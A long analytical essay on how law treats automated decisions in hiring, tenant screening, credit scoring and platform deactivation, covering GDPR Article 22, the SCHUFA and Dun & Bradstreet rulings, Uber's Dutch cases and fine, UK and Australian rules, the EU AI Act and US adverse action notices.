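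Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect in 4.2 million job applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. A separate model for each position, or sometimes a shared one, then either recommended them or did not. The vendor stored the game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications to several employers. Of applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, which is more than chance would produce. An applicant would need to submit 25 applications to reduce that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the rejections closely matched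 what independent decisions would produce.

Some people may be rejected everywhere because they are unsuited to every job they try for. The researchers tested this by running every applicant through every model, and each applicant got at least one recommendation. This does not show that any particular rejection was a mistake, because the study did not test whether the games predict job performance.

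Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different language models tend to make the same errors. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links biases shared across models to unequal rates of exclusion from every job.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that the law is already too hard on machines. If a driver causes a crash, a court asks whether she was negligent, but if a defective machine causes the same crash, its maker is strictly liable. In Abbott's view, this discourages firms from replacing people with safer machines. Under his proposal, a supplier that proves its software is safer on average than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence. The court would judge what the computer did, not how well its makers designed it, because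 what the computer was "thinking" makes no difference to the victim. The supplier would still pay any damages.

Once computers are clearly safer and practical to use, Abbott would instead judge people against computers. A driver who did her best could then be liable because a computer would have braked sooner. Courts already treat clumsy people similarly, holding them to the standard of an ordinary person even when they try their best.

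The proposal would help the hypothetical tenant with another woman's eviction on her file. The screening firm would have to pay her if a reasonable letting agent would have noticed that the date of birth on the eviction record was not hers, even if the firm proved that its software makes fewer mistakes than agents do. But a reasonable agent with 50 files has no duty to commission a $40,000 audit, so at this stage Abbott's test could excuse software from a precaution that Hand's formula requires at the software's scale. This difference would disappear only when courts began to compare software with other software, as Abbott expects them to do eventually.

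His starting point also fits refusals poorly. Product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, so the strict rule he wants to relax generally doesn't apply to software that turns people away. The evidence that a machine is safer can also be weak. Abbott compares human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles, with Tesla's autopilot, which had one known death in about 130 million. One death is far too few to establish a rate. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, sees no need to overturn conventional liability for machines and would instead make it easier for courts to determine fault.

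### Discrimination without a motive

American discrimination law distinguishes between intent and effect. Software has no intentions, so a plaintiff who alleges intentional discrimination has to show that the people who built, chose or kept it intended to discriminate. Mobley could not do this in his case against Workday, but his disparate-impact claims survived because they depend only on effects.

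A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt scrutiny if the gap between the rates is also statistically significant, meaning roughly that it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If software accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the gap is 2.12 times its standard error, so the software fails the check. If a manager accepts 12 of 20 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is still 0.75, but the gap is only 0.95 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. As with the Hand formula, applying the same rule to both is stricter on software because software handles more cases.

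If a practice fails the check, the employer can still defend it as necessary for the job, and the plaintiff can answer that a less discriminatory method would have worked just as well.

Passing the test may not settle much either, because the result depends on which applications the investigator groups together. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. But federal guidelines apply the test job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, about 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The games included no questions about race, and the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model. The main weakness in these figures is that only about 40% of applicants had stated their race.

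In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, though private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. If disparate impact were no longer grounds for liability at all, a firm could replace a prejudiced manager with equally biased software, and a plaintiff would have no motive to prove.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

Much of the argument over a stricter standard concerns explanations. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold software to "an unrealistically high standard", possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A letting agent, for example, may not know why he refused an applicant.

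Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* attacks that argument by reducing it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Someone can accept the first and still reject the second. If the tenant can't find out why the agent or the software made its decision, perhaps both decisions should be more transparent.

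The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022. They pointed out that when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, only an explanation of its design will make sense of what it did. For example, if an update shifted the screening firm's data by one column, the software might read each applicant's number of past addresses as her number of evictions. "Refused because of evictions" would then accurately describe the software's reasoning but wouldn't help anyone find the fault. They also mentioned, without pursuing it, that people, unlike software, have a right to privacy that limits how far anyone may probe their minds.

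The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, told American regulators that firms should have to explain an algorithm's decision only where the law already requires an explanation from people. A lender must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or an algorithm decided, but a taxi driver need not explain why he drove past someone. This rule is consistent, but it gives a tenant no more right to an explanation than she had before. The Center also wants firms whose algorithms could do significant harm to check that they work as intended and to correct harmful results, using methods such as error analysis and bias testing. Nobody expects a landlord to test his letting agent this way, so the Center asks more of software than of people in testing, though not in explanation.

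### A right to a human or to a better machine

Daniel Castro of ITIF, the Center's parent think tank, told Reuters in 2019 that a higher standard "implies that automated decisions are inherently less trustworthy or more dangerous". The audit example suggests otherwise, since the extra duty there comes from the number of files and would apply even to highly trustworthy software if it made enough mistakes.

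In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than Castro and argues for a duty to automate where software does better. She finds it odd that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest. In aviation, by contrast, planes flying with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation must use autopilot. Lobel would compare people and machines on performance, scale, opacity, how easily a failure can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. These criteria are sensible, but software does not do better on all of them. In the tenant's case, the software was quick and cheap, but it would have been easier to trace the failure and find someone liable if a letting agent had made the decision.

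The most thorough case against insisting on a human comes from Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, which concerns decisions by government. Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right:

- People might be more accurate. Huq replies that on tasks both can do, machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall.
- The person affected may want to take part and give her reasons. He doubts that this supports a general right, and thinks that facing a powerful stranger can be more humiliating than dealing with a machine.
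- The state may owe each person reasoned, individual treatment. He answers that officials make many decisions without giving reasons.
- Automation may have wider effects, such as concentrating power. He accepts the worry but thinks that scattered individuals with a right to a human could do little about it.

Huq would still keep machines away from decisions that need moral judgement or data that nobody has. For other decisions, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which at least requires that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards. The second condition is a low bar, because a firm that matches eviction records by name alone would meet it if every other screening firm did the same. Negligence law can be stricter. In 1932, Hand refused to excuse tug owners who lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did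 without them.

One of Huq's examples favours software, and another favours human involvement. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement, which was worse at predicting where those pipes were, and found far fewer. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. A system can be accurate across a million people while the file on one of them is wrong, so Taylor needed someone to correct her record. Her case supports human review after a decision more than a right to have a human make it.

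In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq and concludes that governments should test their systems before use and audit them repeatedly. He expects that people may one day demand machine decisions, especially from agencies that now keep them waiting for years.

Job seekers currently have a strong preference for human involvement in hiring decisions, though Huq suggests that the wish for human review may be little more than "an aesthetic preference" that will fade. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had job seekers choose between hypothetical hiring processes. Involving a human in the decision raised the chance that they chose a process by about 27 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting the error rate from 30% to 10%. People may choose differently when a real job is at stake,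 but a reform that offered these job seekers only a more accurate machine would leave out something they value about as much as a large gain in accuracy.

### How people and software compare

The claim that software decides better than people is hard to test. In one of the largest recent hiring experiments, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. AI interviews raised job offers by 12% and the number of recruits still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. This seems to conflict with the preference for human involvement in the choice experiment, though being interviewed by a machine is different from being rejected by one. As *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, human recruiters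 still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire, so the experiment provides little evidence about letting software decide.

Software may help most where people have little information. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that AI interview reports are especially informative in hiring for junior technical jobs, where CVs reveal little. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) notes that few studies have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

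In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would miss court if released. In their simulations, following its predictions could have reduced crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. These effects were hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the data did not record. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. But they simulated a policy in which the algorithm's ranking determined who was released, and courts do not use such tools that way.

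Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the evidence since then and find it less impressive. Comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results, and the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing in real courts, partly because judges often override them. The tools are also not especially accurate. A standard measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a defendant who later reoffends or misses court than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The pretrial tools in one review scored between 0.64 and 0.73. These scores are a poor guide to what newer software could achieve, because most tools in use rely on older and simpler statistics than Kleinberg's algorithm did.

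They are also a poor guide to whether a tool is well calibrated in the statistical sense, meaning that about 10% of the people it rates at a 10% risk go on to reoffend. A tool can rank defendants correctly and still overestimate everyone's risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration, so a judge who wanted to enforce Huq's right would often lack the most obvious evidence.

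## When European law treats a decision as automated

The European Union already gives people something close to the right to a human decision that Huq argues against. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted which decisions firms and public bodies may leave to software. It covers only decisions made by software alone, so a firm can stay outside it by having a person take part. Uber and its drivers have fought for years over how much that person has to do.

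### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that this is a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody claims the right.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, for example by ending a contract or stopping a benefit. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of "similarly significant" effects. Refusing someone an apartment very likely counts too. Choosing which advertisement someone sees generally does not, as the marketing news site PPC Land notes.

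Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, under European regulators' guidance, a symbolic gesture by a person does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Read literally, "solely" would let a firm escape the article by having an employee click once.

A firm may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The contract exception causes the most argument, because lower cost alone does not make automation necessary. Regulators accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to discard the irrelevant ones. A landlord with forty applications would struggle to make the same case, since he could read them in an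 afternoon.

A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A national law that authorises the decision must provide its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Article 22 therefore generally requires human involvement before the decision, but allows human review afterwards instead when an exception applies.

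### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

A bank could try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by buying a score from another company and having a clerk confirm the result. The scoring company could say that it had only supplied a number, and the bank could say that its clerk had decided.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, made the first of these arguments. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and told it to erase the incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there asked the Court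 of Justice what Article 22 meant.

On December 7, 2023, the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

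A European court could treat the hypothetical tenant's score of 412 as the decision, because the management company rejected everyone under 450. The screening firm could then no longer answer her by saying that the landlord made the decision, as SafeRent's lawyers argued in Mary Louis's case. It would also have trouble finding an exception. The contract she wanted was with the landlord, not the screening firm, so the firm would probably need her explicit consent or a national law that permits such scoring.

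The ruling does not say how much a bank must rely on a score before it is relying on it "strongly". The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Suppose instead that a bank refuses 60 of every 100 applicants with poor scores and lends to the rest because of their savings or a long history as customers. The score still greatly influences the outcome, but a judge could reasonably rule either way. The bank holds the figures that would settle the matter, and the applicant cannot easily get them.

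Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other uses of credit data. According to PPC Land, Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under the article in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### Uber's two reviewers in Kraków

Uber's fraud cases test "solely" more directly, because Uber ran both the software and the human check. Its program, ERAF, used dozens of rules to look for fraud. According to Uber, two members of its risk team then examined the facts, and a driver lost their account only if both agreed.

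The first ruling against Uber settled very little because Uber did not contest the case. The drivers won by default, and nobody tested the evidence about what Uber's staff had done. In the judgment, which Zwenneblog (2022) dates to February 24, 2021, the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had removed a group of drivers by solely automated decisions. It annulled the decisions and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court also ordered Uber to pay the six drivers, five British and one Dutch, more than €100,000 in total, according to UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong?* (2021).

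Two weeks later, the same court decided a case that Uber did contest. WageIndicator's *March 2021* describes a claim by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after a unanimous decision by two employees. The court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

Four drivers wanted to know why Uber had removed them, and their right to some of that information depended on whether the decisions were solely automated. Uber said that its reviewers in Kraków investigated every case by hand. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the decisions were solely automated for three of the four. It found nothing to show that the reviewers' work was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures for drivers whose answers to the reviewers after a temporary block had influenced the final decision.

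The other driver lost both the claim under Article 22 and the claim for information because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview is better than none, but it proves only that somebody listened. The interviewer may have heard a good explanation and confirmed the software's finding anyway.

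The Court of Appeal found only that Uber had failed to show what difference the reviewers in Kraków made, not that they never changed an outcome. This is important for the drivers because Uber holds the records of what its staff did. If the drivers had needed to prove that two strangers in another country were rubber-stamping decisions, they would almost certainly have lost. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, considered the rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" the significant part of the ruling.

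The appeal court had ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors the software had considered and roughly how much each had counted. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, reports that Uber sent only more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. On October 5, 2023, the District Court held that Uber owed two of the drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The penalties would continue until Uber complied.

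### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

The regulators' case began separately, in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of drivers who eventually numbered 171. Under the GDPR, the Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber twice over the same complaint, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts. The fines were €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

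The third decision, dated August 17, 2026, and announced four days later, concerned deactivation itself. It covers events from 2018 to 2022 and two triggers:

| Trigger | What the Dutch authority says the software did |
|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Deactivated the account temporarily |
| Low customer ratings | Deactivated the account temporarily, and permanently if the ratings stayed low |

Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports from a copy of the decision that suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations, whereas the 2023 court case depended on whether two reviewers had done enough. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated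 decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that in 2021 it had deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings. It also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", as reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

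If a court accepted that people made the permanent removals, those removals would not count as solely automated, and a large part of the case against Uber would fail. The argument about brief suspensions concerns the other condition, whether the decision significantly affected the driver. A two-week suspension surely would for someone who has rent to pay, though a twenty-minute one probably would not. The length of the suspensions would therefore matter a great deal, and "usually brief" allows for some long ones.

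The small number of drivers affected and the end of the policies bear on the size of the fine, not on whether Uber broke the law. Dividing the fine among 126 drivers gives about €6.5 million each, but this overstates the amount per driver because the 126 are only those removed for low ratings in a single year. The count excludes the other four years and everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot check whether only a few drivers were affected. The size of the fine also depends on Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion, and the GDPR allows up to 4%.

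Uber has a respectable argument for acting first and reviewing later. If software detects a driver who is cheating passengers, waiting for an employee to read the file before blocking the account leaves the driver free to cheat more of them. Banks freeze cards for the same reason. This argument supports a short automatic block, with a person reviewing the case within hours, but not removing drivers for poor ratings before any review, because ratings build up over months and leave plenty of time for an employee to ask what went wrong.

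Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 8, 2026). The board says Uber has stopped the violations. The fines of 2023 and 2024 are also still in dispute, so the drivers may wait years for the outcome.

The French drivers will not receive any of the fine, because it goes to the state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

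Other drivers want to extend Article 22 beyond removal. The claim in *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by Rechtspraak, is that Uber also breaks the prohibition when its software sets the pay for each trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. These decisions are almost certainly solely automated, since no employee could approve every trip. The other condition, that a decision significantly affects the driver, is harder to meet. Losing one €9 fare does not affect anyone significantly, so the claim seems to need a court to consider the combined effect of thousands of small decisions on a driver's income.

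### What a nominal human step costs

Suppose a platform's software picks out 1,000 drivers a week for removal, and an employee spends 30 seconds on each case. That takes a little over eight hours, which at €25 an hour costs the platform about €208 a week. If this were enough to count as a person making every decision, platforms could avoid Article 22 at very little cost.

The Court of Appeal's ruling makes this riskier, because a judge may ask what the employee did. But if she agreed with the software 995 times out of 1,000, she may have been rubber-stamping its decisions, or the software may have been right all 995 times. The agreement rate doesn't show which, and a driver who receives an email about "a review by our team" knows even less than the judge. Most drivers will never take their case to court. Those who did had a union's support, and they lost at first instance on much the same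 facts.

Under SCHUFA, a court might treat the software's finding as the decision if the reviewers draw strongly on it, even though they reviewed it afterwards. It isn't clear that the ruling extends this far, since one reason for it was that the bank could not explain another company's score. A platform that runs its own software could not make that excuse, so a court might not see the same gap in legal protection.

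Even when applied honestly, the test produces odd results. Metikoš objects that the Amsterdam court limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions, although software often plays a crucial part in decisions that a person formally makes. Austria's regulator had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020. Article 22 also doesn't help a driver whom a careless manager wrongly removes after a proper-looking interview. It regulates how a decision is made, but most people who lose their income care at least as much about whether they deserved to lose it.

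### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposed Article 22 would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, rather than start from an individual right. These conditions would largely be the existing exceptions.

The more important change was to the contract exception. A recital reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) explains that automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the firm would have to use the least intrusive one. The landlord with forty applications could then let software reject all but one, as long as automated selection was necessary for the lease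 in some other sense. It is hard to see what that sense would be, and firms would presumably argue that the requirement amounted to very little.

PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have looked different under this text. The argument that an employee could have checked the ratings would no longer have counted against Uber. The company would still have had to offer drivers a human review on request, and the finding that it had not informed them properly rests on a different article of the law.

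Under the proposal, more of the protection would have come after the decision and only for people who asked for it. People who did not know they could ask would have lost that protection. In research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, which PPC Land also reports, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware they had a right to human intervention.

The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, dropped the change from its first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that wants the whole package rejected, published this account in March. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on October 21. That position mainly concerns the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, according to White's *EU member states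 finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. If it still leaves out the change to Article 22, the Commission will need Parliament's support to revive it.

Parliament's committees for industry and for civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The two committees tend to attract members with rather different views of privacy law. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that rates amendments by their effect on privacy. The 2018 wording still applies, and Parliament and the Council must agree on a single text before it can change.

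### The looser British rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since made the kind of change the Commission wanted and gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A firm may now generally let software make significant decisions alone without needing one of the three exceptions, unless the decision relies on sensitive data, for which strict conditions remain.

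In return, the firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Uber could therefore let software remove a driver in Manchester for low ratings if it told him and gave him a real chance to have a person review the decision. The same removal would be unlawful in Marseille unless an exception applied.

A good argument for the British rule is that reviewing decisions only after a complaint lets a firm spend its reviewers' time on disputed cases rather than on thousands that nobody disputes. An employee with ten complaints to consider may do better work than one with 1,000 files to approve. But the driver loses his account before the review and earns nothing while he waits, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for the review.

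The Act also keeps the distinction that caused trouble in Amsterdam. Its safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so a firm still gains by claiming that a person was meaningfully involved. Anyone judging that claim must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's behaviour or characteristics. That should make it harder to count two reviewers who merely confirm a fraud score as meaningful involvement. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts, and a future government could use them to accept quite a light check.

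### Australia asks whether the removal was fair

Australia's law on deactivation applies regardless of how automated the decision was. Under 2024 amendments to the Fair Work Act, a platform worker deactivated on or after February 26, 2025, can ask the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, to decide whether the deactivation was unfair. The Commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct, and whether it followed a code that generally requires a warning, reasons and a chance to respond. If the deactivation was unfair, the Commission can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost pay.

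| Rule | Can software alone remove a driver? | What if a person really made the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 today | Only under one of three exceptions | Article 22 gives the driver nothing |
| The Commission's proposal | Under similar exceptions, with an easier contract test | The same |
| United Kingdom | Generally yes, with safeguards afterwards | The Act's safeguards do not apply |
| Australia | The platform must show a fair reason and process | The same test applies |

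The Amsterdam driver whom Uber interviewed would have had a better chance in Australia. There, the interview would count in Uber's favour as part of a fair process, but the driver could still argue that no fraud had taken place. Nor would the platform benefit from paying somebody to click through 1,000 files, because a click does not supply a valid reason for the decision. The Australian approach is close to the standard of accountability for decisions made by people.

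The law is much narrower than Article 22 in other respects. It protects people who have worked through a platform regularly for at least six months and earn below a set limit, so it does not cover a refused tenant or borrower. It also excludes some suspensions of up to seven business days, including those for reasonably suspected fraud. The Commission might therefore be unable to act on many of the short suspensions that Uber defends in the Dutch case, even if software alone imposed them.

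An Australian driver must also bring an individual claim, normally within 21 days, but gets the account back if the claim succeeds. The French drivers left their case to a human rights group and two regulators, who could look at Uber's system as a whole. They have waited six years, and the €825 million fine has not compensated any of them for lost earnings.

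## What reasons are owed, and what an explanation can do

A driver who wants to argue that her removal was unfair, or a borrower who thinks her score is wrong, first has to find out what the firm counted against her. Firms can reasonably object that the formula may be a trade secret and that most customers would not understand it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with both objections in a 2025 case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

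### The customer with very good credit

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the assessment. The bureau said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The score it sent her showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

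An Austrian court ruled against the bureau in October 2019. The bureau added nothing to its explanation, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had been told enough. She went to court again. This time the judges appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a year's worth of scores from the same formula, so that she could check the explanation against them.

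On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. It must do this however complex the system is. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

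The phrase "actually applied" is the most useful part of the ruling. If the bureau calculated one score for CK and another for the phone company, it has to explain the difference, which a general description of how credit scoring works would not do.

The Court said that a complex formula is not enough by itself, which makes sense for a model with hundreds of variables. But it did not forbid firms to disclose formulas, and one with three terms may be the best explanation there is, since the applicant can check it with a calculator.

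A firm that claims trade secrecy must now hand the information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. Letting an authority or court decide is a sensible compromise, but it requires a judge or official who can understand the material and an applicant willing to start proceedings. CK waited more than five years after winning her first case to learn what information that win entitled her to.

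### Whether Article 86 applies yet

CK's right covers only solely automated decisions, although the SCHUFA ruling extends it to some scores that a bank's staff rely on. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader because it covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so human involvement does not remove the duty to explain. The person can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it affects her legally or in a similarly significant way and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

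These high-risk systems are mostly those listed in Annex III to the Act, which includes software for hiring, managing workers and assessing creditworthiness. The list does not name ordinary tenant screening, though it may cover a landlord who buys a credit score. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the explanation, as BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) points out. (BEUC is the umbrella group for Europe's national consumer organisations.) CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR.

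It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date remained August 2, 2026, so Article 86 appears to apply already.

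A lender could object that the article defining high-risk systems is among the postponed provisions, so no system can be high-risk in law until December 2027. A refused applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too but did not. The applicant's reading fits the text better, though the lender's makes some practical sense, because developers do not yet have to give deployers the instructions they would need to explain a system's output.

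The Act's exemption for older systems may matter more in the long run. The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A bank could apparently install a scoring product in 2028 and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, provided that the developer first sold it in 2026 and hasn't changed the design. Lenders retrain their models often, so how many systems stay exempt depends heavily on whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age.

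### What an American lender has to say

Since the 1970s, American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and the rule is the same whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her. This adverse action notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender may not simply say that her score was too low.

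To see how much a notice reveals, suppose a lender uses this formula, with a pass mark of 1.0:

Score = 0.5 × income in tens of thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × years at current address

An applicant earns 30,000, has two missed payments on file and has lived at her address for a year. She scores 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 0.2, and the lender refuses her.

The official commentary on the rules lets the lender choose its reasons by comparing her with people who only just passed. Suppose they typically earn 32,000 and have one missed payment and one year at their address, which gives a score of 1.1. She scores 0.1 lower than they do on income and 0.8 lower on missed payments, so missed payments are the main reason. But the lender doesn't have to state in the notice how many missed payments it counted or how much each one lowered her score. The commentary also allows a lender to write "length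 of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If one of her two missed payments was recorded by mistake, she can tell from the notice which part of her file to check, but not what the mistake is.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy, and she can dispute any false entry she finds. The act also covers landlords, so the email telling the hypothetical tenant she was refused broke the law by blaming an unnamed "third-party screening service". But because she was not applying for credit, federal law does not entitle her to a statement of reasons.

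In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not give vague reasons for denying credit just because their models were too complex to explain. The Bureau has since become much less active, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. Lenders must still give applicants notice of their reasons because the statute requires it, and applicants can sue over a breach themselves.

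### The nearest passing applicant

An adverse action notice names a factor but doesn't state how large a difference would have mattered. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without disclosing the model. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

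Earlier that year, Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued with Luciano Floridi that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, but came close to adopting their remedy. It told the Vienna court that it might be enough to inform CK how far different data would have changed her result.

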